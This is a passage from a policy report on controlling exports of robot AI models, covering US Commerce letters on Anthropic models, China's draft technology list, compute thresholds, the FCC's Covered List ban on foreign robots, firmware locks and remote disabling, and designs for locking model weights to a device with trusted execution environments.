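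Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the regulations also allows BIS to require a licence for any item it regulates if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those services, but find three weaknesses in how it used its powers:

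- Commerce apparently treated the model itself as technology, which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not name that item.
- It treated online access as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS that power.
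- It used a provision tied to particular countries to require licences for foreigners from every country.

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. On 26 June a second letter exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had withdrawn the controls on both models. According to 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a trade office in Shenzhen, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards and release procedures for later models, and to report malicious activity. The suit was still pending, so no court had decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

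The letters are a mixed precedent for robot models. Shipping a robot abroad with its weights on board transfers a file, so Commerce would not need the doubtful argument about remote access. It would still have to classify the weights. If it called them technology for using a robot, it would face the problem that almost no commercial robot is on the US control list. A temporary 0Y521 entry, which Mayer Brown suggests for large AI models, would be a cleaner solution because Commerce could define robot weights there directly.

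Anthropic could obey within hours because the models ran on servers it could switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress how suddenly businesses and government users in allied countries lost access, and recommend open weights as one form of insurance. A foreign factory with a model already on its robots is similarly protected, because a letter to the robots' maker would stop the next shipment but leave earlier copies running.

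### China's draft list

China has been considering its own controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, Announcement No. 48 requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license a foreigner to use it.

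China's draft rules would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents for uses such as national defence. They would also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). π0 has 2.7 billion parameters, about 1/740 of that parameter threshold.

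Small robot models would probably fall outside the controls even without a size limit. In a statement reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said that installing a restricted model locally for a foreign customer would need a licence, but offering it through an online service or through "lightweight" deployment on the customer's device would not. The ministry did not say how small a model must be to count as lightweight, but a compressed model on a robot's own computer fits the description well. The ministry also said that the controls do not extend to products made with a listed technology.

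The exemption makes sense if officials worry about the largest models and expect a shrunken copy to be much less capable. It makes less sense for robots, because developers keep a robot's model small so it can react in time. A Chinese exporter would still have to check Announcement No. 63, because its entry on motion control technology for legged robots might cover the same weights.

China's draft also treats publication differently from US rules. It would not control technology that is already public, but releasing new technology as open source would count as an export that needs a licence. The ministry promises to grant these licences almost automatically, though officials could tighten the procedure later. BIS has no such procedure for ordinary software, because its rules don't cover software once it is published.

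### How far a robot model falls below 10²⁶

The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations.

π0's language model is a version of Google's Gemma with about 2 billion parameters, which Google reports training on 3 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²² operations, or about 1/2,800 of the threshold in 4E091. This leaves out the vision encoder, the action part and the training on robot data. Even if those stages multiplied the total by ten, the model would still be about 280 times too small.

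A larger robot model would not change the result much. The table shows the same calculation for the two bigger versions of π0 that Jiang and colleagues considered, using generous guesses for the amount of training text.

| Language model | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters (π0) | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²² | 0.04% |
| 9.1 billion parameters | 15 trillion (assumed) | 8.2 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
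| 16.7 billion parameters | 30 trillion (assumed) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

A developer would have to train a 2-billion-parameter model on more than 8,000 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rule for models built on open weights would not cover π0 either. Its developers would have had to add at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 700 times what Google used to train the language model.

BIS could lower the threshold, but only a figure below 3.6 × 10²² would be sure to cover a model like π0. Gemma itself, which only writes text, would then need a licence too if Google had not published it, as would many models that summarise emails on a phone. Robot training accounts for too little of the total computing for a threshold to separate robot models from text models. A computing threshold was a reasonable way to identify the most capable general models in 2025, and BIS never claimed that it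 measured what a robot can do.

### Function, training data or end use

A definition by function could follow the 2020 example. BIS might list weights "trained to turn camera images into motor commands for a machine that moves or handles objects". That would cover π0 and On-Device 2 whatever their size, if their developers kept them private. It would also cover the weights in a robot lawnmower, so officials would have to add performance conditions, such as success with objects the robot has never handled. A developer can measure that, but the result depends on the robot and the test. The definition would miss Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a task and leaves the motor commands to another model. It would also miss any general model that the customer fine-tunes for a robot after delivery.

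Training data is a second possible test, and the Chinese draft already uses it. A government could require a licence for any policy trained on recordings of soldiers handling weapons, or on data from defence sites. Developers know what they trained on, and few civilian companies would be affected. But officials cannot simply read the training data off the weights, so they would have to rely on the developer's records. The test would also miss a buyer who later trains the model further on such data. A model like On-Device 2 needs little data to adapt to a new body, and an army could record its own examples for a new task.

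A rule based on end use needs no technical definition. The military-intelligence provision in the letter to Anthropic applies to any item under the regulations, so BIS could use it for a 15 MB policy as easily as for a giant language model. The rule would not affect most factories and hospitals. But it works only if the exporter or BIS knows who will use the robot and for what, and a distributor who resells robots can hide both. Like the other two tests, it does not cover published weights.

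For robot models, controls based on both function and end use would work better than controls based on either alone. BIS could use a broad functional definition to decide which exporters must name the final user and keep records, and then refuse the few sales that worry it. Sellers of lawnmowers would face paperwork but no long wait for a decision. Training data would be most useful as a reason to refuse a particular model, because too many dangerous models would pass a general test based on it.

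### What a body adds

One objection to any rule on weights is that a model's abilities depend partly on what it is connected to. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the improvement from connecting a model to sensors and motors "embodiment gain". They argue that much AI policy is based on the assumption that training computation and data determine what a model can do, and that its developer can therefore test it for dangers before release. Once someone puts a model that could only give information into a robot, it can act physically, and a mistake that would have produced a wrong answer can injure somebody. The paper lists embodiment among the limits that may become more important.

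Goemans and colleagues also describe "asset gain", which comes from giving a model something its developer never had, such as military hardware or classified data. Few organisations own such assets, but the effect may be large. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. If an army's private recordings improved a robot model that much, a licence decision based on the original weights would be badly out of date.

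On-Device 2's published test results give little idea of what it would do on a machine that walks. A licensing officer who receives an application for the weights alone would have to guess which robot body the buyer plans to use, and the buyer could switch to another later.

Goemans and colleagues themselves recommend that governments keep rules on models and add others for the systems built from models and the companies that supply them. Supporters of weight controls can accept this. A robot with a strong body but a poor control policy still performs poorly, so denying someone the weights is worthwhile even if the weights do not account for everything the robot can do. An exporter could also apply for a license for a particular pairing of model and body, which would let the licensing officer judge the combination.

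This answers the objection well when the same government licenses both parts. The United States has almost no controls on commercial robot bodies, so a US rule on weights would be nearly the only control. Licensing a pairing also assumes that the weights stay in the approved body. The recipient can promise this, but a robot maker that has handed over an unprotected file cannot tell whether the weights are running on another machine.

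## The case for controlling firmware, updates and market access

Most buyers still depend on a robot's maker after the sale to fix the software, supply spare parts and apply for permission to sell the next model. Supporters of this position want governments to use that dependence, because it lasts for years after officials grant an export licence.

The maker controls the robot's software by signing every firmware update with a secret key, and the robot's start-up program refuses software that lacks the signature. Whoever has the key can repair the robot, lower its top speed or leave its faults unfixed. A maker can also program the robot to obey a shutdown command sent over the network, or to stop unless it receives a new signed permission every month. Market access gives governments influence over the maker, because a company that wants to sell next year's model in a country has a reason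 to follow that country's rules about this year's model.

### The US Covered List decision

The United States has tried controlling market access on a large scale. Nearly every electronic device gives off radio waves, so importers need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to sell a new model. The FCC must not authorise equipment on its Covered List, which names equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list. Agencies convened by the White House had concluded that hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or take control of the machines remotely. The law required the FCC to act on that finding.

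The law firm Steptoe sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

- it can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground
- it operates at a distance from a human, on commands or sensor data
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
- it has a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- it has a component capable of a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second
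- it runs software, on board or remotely, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command, "including firmware and AI or machine-learning model weights"

The definition excludes cars, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. It covers remote software, so a maker cannot avoid it by moving the model to a server. But the model's weights matter only in identifying what counts as a robot. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. A robot that qualifies as American can therefore run a Chinese model, and a new Chinese-made robot needs an exemption even if it runs NVIDIA's GR00T.

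The Unitree B2 and G1 and the AgiBot G2 all fit this definition, although China's licensing rule covers only the B2's body. Two arms bolted to a factory bench do not fit it, even if they run π0, which can do far more than the software in a vacuum cleaner. A robot built without any network component does not fit it either. A G2 that is left disconnected still does, because the definition depends on what the robot's components can do.

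A robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails a test borrowed from US government purchasing rules. The company must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley notes that parts from allies count as foreign, so the test treats a German gearbox the same as a Chinese one.

The purchasing rules waive the 65% requirement for goods already sold in quantity on the commercial market. In *准入式贸易管控* (2026), the Chinese lawyers 蒋, 熊 and 叶 consider it unsettled whether that waiver applies to the Covered List. If it does, some companies could assemble robots in Ohio almost entirely from Chinese parts. Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the ban, thinks the waiver does not apply, because it concerns government purchases and the list concerns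 imports and sales. Alden wants the FCC to confirm this.

### Exemptions and updates

A maker whose robot counts as foreign can ask the Department of War for conditional approval until 1 January 2028. In its application, the maker must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, list every component and its country of origin, and identify who supplies the software updates. It must also provide a timetable for manufacturing in the United States, with planned investment and hiring. Steptoe's list of requirements includes the software's origin but no test of what it does, so the process focuses much more on who controls the maker and its updates than on the model.

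The first approvals went to four Husqvarna robot lawnmowers on 9 September, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert logs further rounds up to 2 December. *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026) reports that 13 makers had exemptions by the end of October, but the American start-up Matic was the only one that sells robot vacuums. The big Chinese brands Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs had no exemptions, though they may not have applied.

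An FCC fact sheet (2026) confirms that the ban still lets people keep the robots they own, shops import and sell models authorised before 28 July, and federal agencies buy any robots they choose. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries.

The FCC had to decide separately whether to allow updates. Under rules in force since December 2025, makers cannot modify equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorised it earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, this blocked software changes to foreign drones and routers until the FCC issued waivers, which it extended in May 2026. For robots, the FCC issued a waiver on the day of the ban. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class* (2026) says that, until at least 1 January 2029,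 makers can send authorised robots updates that reduce harm to consumers. Security patches and fixes that keep the robot working qualify. The FCC did not specify whether a new control policy that teaches the robot to climb stairs would qualify.

This waiver doesn't cover hardware changes. If a chip goes out of production, the maker needs individual permission to replace it. The FCC granted the first such permission in October, according to *Covered List Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley. The FCC also makes exceptions to protect American industry. It gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip manufacturing, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026).

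蒋, 熊 and 叶 say makers may redesign a robot to stay below the weight or connection limits, but warn against sham changes and false declarations. The FCC has already opened such a case over a drone. Odyssey Robot, a company registered in Delaware, had stated that it developed the drone in California and that a Texas firm, eTak, assembled it. A security researcher disputed this, eTak denied any business relationship, and the test reports showed that laboratories in China had tested the drone. On 21 July 2026 the FCC gave Odyssey ten days to explain why it should keep its authorisation. The FCC had approved the drone on the company's word and began investigating only after an outsider complained.

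### What an exporting state could borrow

The Covered List governs only what enters the American market. A US company can still ship its newest weights to any country without asking the FCC, and the list does not stop AgiBot from selling the same robot in Munich.

An exporting state could still copy parts of it. Wording that includes weights "locally or remotely" would let officials license the robot and its model as one item, settling a question that China's Announcement No. 63 leaves open. The state could also ask each exporter who controls the update key, and approve a specific model of robot with a specific software version. Later versions would then need approval too, giving officials regular opportunities to check on the buyer.

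Enforcement is harder. An importing state can deny a maker access to a market it wants. An exporting state has no such power over a foreign owner, but it can order its own companies to stop supplying that owner. The United States did this in May 2019, when it put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist. Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, although a temporary licence allowed updates to existing phones until August 2020. Huawei lost many of its customers abroad, but by June 2021 it was moving its phones to its own operating system. Few robot owners could write replacement software, but a government that owned thousands of robots might pay someone to do it.

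### Earlier controls on cars, routers and tractors

The closest precedent for the robot ban is the US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025. Starting with 2027 models, it bars the sale of passenger cars whose communications or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The rule extends to communications hardware starting with 2030 models. Sidley contrasts this gradual start with the robot ban, which took effect immediately and applies to every foreign country.

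The car rule exempts firmware that only runs an individual hardware component, as well as most open-source software. It also lets carmakers keep Chinese code written before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese company maintains or changes it afterwards. A Chinese supplier could therefore hand its code to a Western firm before that date, and the cars could keep running it. A similar exemption for robots would let a Chinese AI model stay in American machines as long as a non-Chinese company did any later training. The car rule's effect on Chinese carmakers is hard to measure, because high tariffs had already kept their brands almost entirely out of the United States. The burden falls mainly on other carmakers, which have to trace where their software came from.

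Firmware locks on routers have a longer history. In 2014 the FCC required makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment to stop anyone from reprogramming it to transmit outside its approved limits, because some users' devices had interfered with weather radar at airports. In guidance from March 2015, the FCC asked makers how they blocked DD-WRT, a free replacement for a router's firmware. After users protested, the FCC removed the question that November and said it only wanted to protect the radio settings.

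Some makers locked everything anyway, because it was the cheapest way to comply. TP-Link did so on routers for the US market in 2016. Developers of OpenWrt, another free system, bypassed the lock on some models by adding the region code that TP-Link's updater checked for. In August 2016 TP-Link paid the FCC $200,000 to settle a case about a different fault, which let owners of some routers raise the transmission power above the legal limit by selecting another country. As part of the settlement, it agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. On some of its routers, Linksys had locked only the radio limits, which it kept in separate, protected memory, and let owners replace the rest of the firmware.

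Remote disabling has worked at least once in a war. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. The thieves moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they found that the combine harvesters had been locked remotely. CNN's source, a Ukrainian businessman, said the thieves had found consultants to try to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts. American farmers had been installing cracked Deere software from Eastern Europe since at least 2017, so such help was plausible. The lock stopped the thieves from using the harvesters as they were, but it worked only if the machines could receive a command.

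A lock can also work without a connection. A repair company hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, because trains built by Newag would not start after servicing. The group got the trains running again and, in December 2023, reported finding code that disabled them after a long stay at the coordinates of a Newag competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility. Drone makers have also used location limits, and some owners have removed them with modified firmware.

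### A robot that stays offline

The Bavarian factory from the first section never connects its G2 to a network. If AgiBot withholds all updates, the robot does the same work after a month as on the first day, and the factory misses at most a few bug fixes. Withholding updates would also have little effect on an army that needs robot dogs for a six-week operation.

After two years, the loss would be larger but still partial. Google DeepMind released its second On-Device model 13 months after the first, so at that pace the factory would miss one or two generations. The factory would also have trouble giving the robot new tasks, unless AgiBot let customers fine-tune the model themselves. An owner who could install other software might switch to a published model, but a firmware lock would prevent that unless the owner replaced the robot's computer.

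Security faults would also remain, and keeping a robot off the internet would not remove all of them. In September 2025 researchers disclosed that several Unitree robots, including the B2 and G1, used the same built-in keys for setting up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take control of a robot, and an infected robot could attack others nearby. An owner without the fix would have to disable Bluetooth or keep strangers out of range.

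Withholding spare parts could hurt owners sooner than withholding software. If a battery lasts for 1,000 full charges and a robot needs three a day, the owner will need a new one after about 11 months. Other suppliers may sell batteries, but a gearbox or joint that fits only one model is harder to replace. Owners with many robots can strip some for parts to repair the rest.

An expiring permission would change the result. If the G2 needed a new signed file every 30 days, the factory's robot would stop within a month of AgiBot refusing to issue one. The factory could deliver the file on a USB stick, so the robot would not need a network. But the robot would need a clock that its owner could not set back, and AgiBot would have to persuade customers to accept a machine that stops working without the company's consent. Like any firmware lock, the permission would have no effect on copied weights,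 so some supporters also want to encrypt the weights.

### Repair, security and trust

Digital locks that stop thieves can also block repairs. US copyright law restricts breaking these locks, with exceptions that officials renew every three years. Owners may break the locks to repair tractors and many consumer devices. In 2024 repair groups asked for an exception for commercial and industrial equipment, but got one only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants. A factory that bypasses the lock on an industrial robot to fix it may therefore be breaking the law, even if it owns the robot.

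Supporters can respond by adopting Linksys's solution and locking only the limits on speed and force. That would still protect people near the robot and let owners repair almost everything. But it would do little to control what the robot is used for, because a robot dog can carry a weapon while staying within its speed limit. To prevent someone from training it to do so, the lock would also have to cover the policy.

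A remote off switch also creates a security risk, because anyone who obtains the maker's signing key could stop or reprogram every robot that accepts it. Sidley notes that the agencies behind the US ban relied partly on a fault found in 2026 that exposed camera images and floor plans from thousands of household robots. A system could require signatures from both the maker and the customer, but then the customer could refuse the shutdown. Permissions that expire unless the maker renews them avoid the need for a shutdown command, but the robots could stop working if the maker goes out of business. When the American company Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, owners of its children's robot Moxie learned that it would stop working without the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let owners run a server themselves.

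Withheld updates and remote deactivation give foreign buyers another reason for suspicion. Alden lists both among the dangers of foreign robots, along with spying and attacks on infrastructure. If China required its makers to install off switches for use against foreign customers, it would confirm the strongest argument for banning their robots. RTHK (2026) reports that Beijing rejects that argument and accuses Washington of stretching national security to suppress Chinese companies. Buyers may tolerate the risk while Chinese companies dominate the market, but each visible use of an off switch would make a more expensive robot without one look like better value.

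Supporters of remote locks can point out that the dealer in Melitopol had reason to want one. An anti-theft lock that the owner controls is easy to sell for that reason, but it gives a government no power over the owner, whom export-control officials usually worry about.

American laboratories object to the Covered List on more practical grounds, because they rely overwhelmingly on Unitree's humanoids, the only ones on sale with an open development platform. Alden accepts this but replies that the G1 remains available and that a company or research institution can import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing and development. The FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40, which Alden supports. Forty robots are enough for most university laboratories, though perhaps not for a company that collects training data with a large fleet.

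This reply also weakens Alden's prediction that the ban will create demand for an American rival to Unitree. Alden writes that most American demand for foreign humanoids comes from researchers and that the ban will barely reduce it. As long as laboratories can import thousands of Chinese robots, an American maker gains few customers from the ban. A limit of 40 would help that maker more, but it would hurt the groups that need the most robots.

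## The case for locking the weights to the device

Supporters of device locks want to make copied weights useless, which a firmware lock cannot do. The maker can encrypt the weights so that only an approved robot can decrypt them. A customer abroad could then use the model without having a readable copy, much as a phone can play a rented film that its owner cannot copy.

Such a lock would also strengthen export licensing, because officials could require it instead of relying on the buyer's promise to leave the model in the approved robot. With the lock in place, Google DeepMind could offer a model like On-Device 2 to customers it knows less well than its trusted testers. Security specialists consider the underlying technology important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. In its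 ranking by importance, hardware that protects running AI components comes fourth and a tamper-resistant module for weights comes eighth. The ranking covers AI systems in general, not robots specifically.

### From a key in the chip to a running model

Suppose a German company sells a warehouse robot to a logistics firm in Chile, with a model the size of π0 on board. To lock the model to the robot, the company first burns a random secret key into the processor's fuses at the factory. Fuses are microscopic parts that can be written only once. Only the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) can read this key. The TEE is isolated from the main operating system, so even someone with full control of the robot's Linux software should be unable to see inside it. The processor also holds a private key for signing messages, and the processor's manufacturer certifies the matching public key.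 The robot can use all of these keys without a network connection.

When a worker switches the robot on, a process called secure boot checks its software. A program built permanently into the chip verifies the maker's signature on the first piece of start-up software, which verifies the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If anyone has altered a piece, the robot won't start. Secure boot works offline for as long as the chip lasts. But a robot that gets no updates will keep accepting its old software even after the maker has found a flaw in it.

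The weights are stored encrypted on the robot's disk, so the Chilean firm can copy the 5.4 GB file but cannot read it without the key. The encryption should also detect any change to the file. Otherwise, an attacker might flip bits in it and work out the weights from how the model's outputs change, as Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026).

The maker's server releases the key to this file only after remote attestation. The server sends the robot a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The TEE combines that number with a fingerprint of the software the robot has started, signs both with the chip's private key and sends them back. The server checks the manufacturer's certificate, compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software, and encrypts the file key so that only this robot's TEE can open it.

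A robot without a network cannot complete attestation live, but a technician can carry the messages back and forth on a USB stick. One exchange may be enough, because the TEE can store the key in a form that opens only if the same software has started. However, the maker can then no longer refuse the key each time the robot starts. WaTZ, an earlier system, contacts a server before it starts a protected program, which Vandenberghe and colleagues consider unsuitable for devices that start without internet access. Their own design does not use attestation. The maker sets up the key before delivery, and the TEE derives it from the secret in the fuses.

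The TEE uses the key to decrypt the weights into protected memory, runs the model and passes only motor commands to the rest of the robot. This step also works offline.

The maker limits how long the customer can use the model by adding a signed licence that names the robot, the model and an end date. The TEE checks the licence before it uses the key. The robot repeats the attestation at each renewal, over a network or by USB stick, so the maker learns which software the robot is running and can decline to extend the licence.

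### Clocks, counters and location checks

To stop the owner from setting the date back, the TEE needs its own battery-backed clock and a record of the latest time that clock has reached. If the battery fails, the strict rule is to treat the licence as expired. A dead battery worth a few euros would then stop the robot until someone renewed the licence.

A usage counter does not need a clock. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built one for small devices that recognise images. The provider signs a limit on how many times the device may run the model. The TEE keeps the count where other software cannot change it, and every request must carry a higher number than the last.

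A robot would use up such an allowance quickly. At four cycles per second, 16 hours a day for 30 days, π0 would run 4 × 57,600 × 30 = 6.9 million times. Saving the count after every run would also wear out many kinds of memory, so counting minutes of operation, 28,800 over the same period, would be more practical. A limit on minutes would let a customer leave the robot idle for a season without losing what they had paid for, but it would also let someone store a stolen robot for a year and then use the rest of the allowance.

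Kiri and colleagues also intend the counter to hinder imitation, because an imitator needs many recorded outputs. This works for a sensor that runs its model only occasionally. A warehouse robot produces millions of outputs in normal use, so any limit low enough to hinder an imitator would also stop the robot.

A location check would let the maker refuse renewal if the robot had left Chile. Satellite positioning is unreliable inside a warehouse, and an owner can fake its signals. The main alternative is to time a message, a method that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes for AI chips. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. On a mobile network the round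 trip might take 40 milliseconds, which shows only that the robot is within 6,000 km of the server. If the server is in Santiago, that range includes all of South America.

The method also needs a live connection. A USB stick takes hours or days to arrive, so a customer who renews that way cannot prove where the robot is. The maker could require a brief wired connection at each renewal, but some customers do not want to connect the robot at all.

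### Why a VLA does not fit

The hardest step is running the model inside the TEE. Jetson computers use TrustZone, a common TEE for Arm processors, which divides the processor into a "normal world" for Linux and a "secure world" for sensitive programs. TrustZone mainly handles small jobs such as checking a fingerprint or unlocking a film. In OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, a program can use only one processor core at a time. Vandenberghe and colleagues also found that OP-TEE could not load a 14.9 MiB program containing a small image classifier, and the weights of π0 are about 350 times that size.

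Even with more memory, the model would be too slow without the graphics processor (GPU). π0's action part uses two operations per parameter for each of 50 actions in each of ten refinement steps, so it needs 2 × 300 million × 50 × 10 = 300 billion operations per plan. If one core managed 100 billion operations per second, the action part alone would take three seconds. Each plan would cover only two and a half seconds of movement, so the robot would keep stopping to wait for the next one. The vision encoder and language model would add to the delay.

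### Four published designs

Vandenberghe and colleagues built a working system on a Jetson AGX Orin. They compiled models into WebAssembly, a portable program format, so that developers would not have to rewrite them for the secure world. Their largest test model, a 13.6 MiB image classifier, ran 5.6% slower inside the TEE than the same WebAssembly program outside it. A maker switching from ordinary software would see a larger slowdown, because a conventionally compiled version in Linux took about half as long as either WebAssembly version.

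The secure world itself caused little of this delay. A set of standard calculations compiled directly for it ran only 2.6% slower than in Linux. WebAssembly caused most of the delay. The system also cannot use the GPU.

VECODI protects a much smaller model on much smaller hardware, a microcontroller board with 256 KB of working memory. The model, another image classifier, takes up 76 KB, and Kiri and colleagues encrypted only its last three layers, about half of the total. The model runs in the normal world, but the TEE blocks all other software from that part of memory. This adds 0.83 milliseconds to a run of 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07%. It also reduces the code in the secure world from about 35,000 lines to 1,523, which leaves fewer places for mistakes.

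Running the model outside the secure world is attractive for VLAs because the GPU is there. But VECODI isolates the model by switching off interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current task, for the whole run. A robot would be dangerous if its only processor could not respond to its collision sensor for more than a second. Its maker would need a second processor for safety functions or another way to isolate the model.

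The system closest to a VLA in size, *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), uses a newer kind of TEE, Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). CCA can create protected virtual machines, called realms, as large as the available memory. *AgenTEE* puts a language model in one realm and the program that uses it in another. Each realm starts with public software and sends an attestation report to its owner, who sends the weights or other secrets only after checking it.

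Because no commercial CCA hardware was available, the team used a Rock 5B, a cheap single-board computer, with software that reproduces CCA's functions. Their largest model was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, in a compressed file of 773 MB. The weights of π0 would take up about 1.35 GB at similar precision, less than twice as much. Protection slowed a typical chatbot answer by 4.2%, from 278 to 290 seconds. The tests ran on a weak processor without GPU support, so they show that protection adds little delay but not that such a system could control a robot. Arm plans an extension that would let a realm use a GPU securely.

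Vinjam and Narukulla (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a licensing system for PCs and office workstations that is closer to what a robot maker would sell. A licensing server would check the device's attestation report and issue the decryption key in a token that only that device could open. The weights and token would not work if copied to another machine. Updates would send only the changed weights, which the paper estimates would make a minor update 95–98% smaller. The paper describes no prototype of the licensing system.

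The proposal also does not ensure that the weights stay protected once they are unlocked. It accepts several kinds of security hardware, including the TPM, a small chip found in most PCs. A TPM can protect a key but cannot run a model, so the decrypted weights would have to sit in the computer's ordinary memory unless other hardware protected them.

| Design | What the team built | Largest model | Cost in speed | Has it run a model the size of π0? |
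|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandenberghe and colleagues | Working system on a Jetson AGX Orin, without the GPU | 13.6 MiB | 5.6% against WebAssembly in Linux; about double the time of ordinary code | No |
| Kiri and colleagues | Working system on a microcontroller | 76 KB, half of it encrypted | 0.07%, plus 230 ms for an optional signed proof | No |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Prototype on a Rock 5B that imitates CCA | 773 MB | About 4% for the largest model | No |
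| Vinjam and Narukulla | Design only | None | Not measured | No |

All three working systems assume that the attacker does not physically tamper with the hardware, but a robot's buyer can do so in private. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, as in nuclear safeguards. That standard suits a chip that counts computations but suits weights less well, because an inspector who finds a broken seal cannot retrieve a file that the owner has already copied.

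### What a robot maker can do with a Jetson Thor

NVIDIA's developer guide for Jetson computers documents secure boot with keys in fuses, disk encryption and a version of OP-TEE. A robot maker can use these features to protect the encryption key and the stored weights file. But they don't hide the weights from Linux once the GPU is using them, because Linux runs the GPU's driver and shares memory with the GPU.

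NVIDIA already sells GPUs that close this gap for data centres. The H100 has a TEE on the GPU itself, with keys fused in during manufacture, signed firmware and attestation reports. According to Ansari, its main limitation is that it does not support work spread over several GPUs. This would be a serious problem for training a large model, but not for running π0, which fits on one. Robot makers need the same protection in a chip that a robot's battery can power, and an H100 can draw 700 watts, more than five times the Thor's maximum of 130.

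Until then, the practical option is to lock the whole computer. Secure boot lets only the maker's version of Linux start, the owner gets no administrator access, and the weights are decrypted into ordinary memory that no approved program will reveal. Games consoles have long used similar restrictions. The model can still use the GPU and runs at almost full speed. But its secrecy depends on all of Linux and every program with access to the model's memory, whereas with a TEE it would depend on a few thousand or tens of thousands of lines of code.

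A locked computer is also a poor product for anyone who wants to write their own software, so the laboratories that rely on Unitree's open humanoids would probably reject one. A warehouse operator who only needs a robot to move boxes has less reason to object.

### Proposals to locate AI chips

US lawmakers have been considering a different way to control hardware after export, which is to verify its location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a response to large-scale smuggling, which undermines US export controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered high-performance chips in two categories of the US control list, 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered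 with it.

A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement, that within a year of enactment the Commerce Department must make exporters secure covered chips with a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. Commerce could choose location signals, but it could also settle for periodic inspections. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

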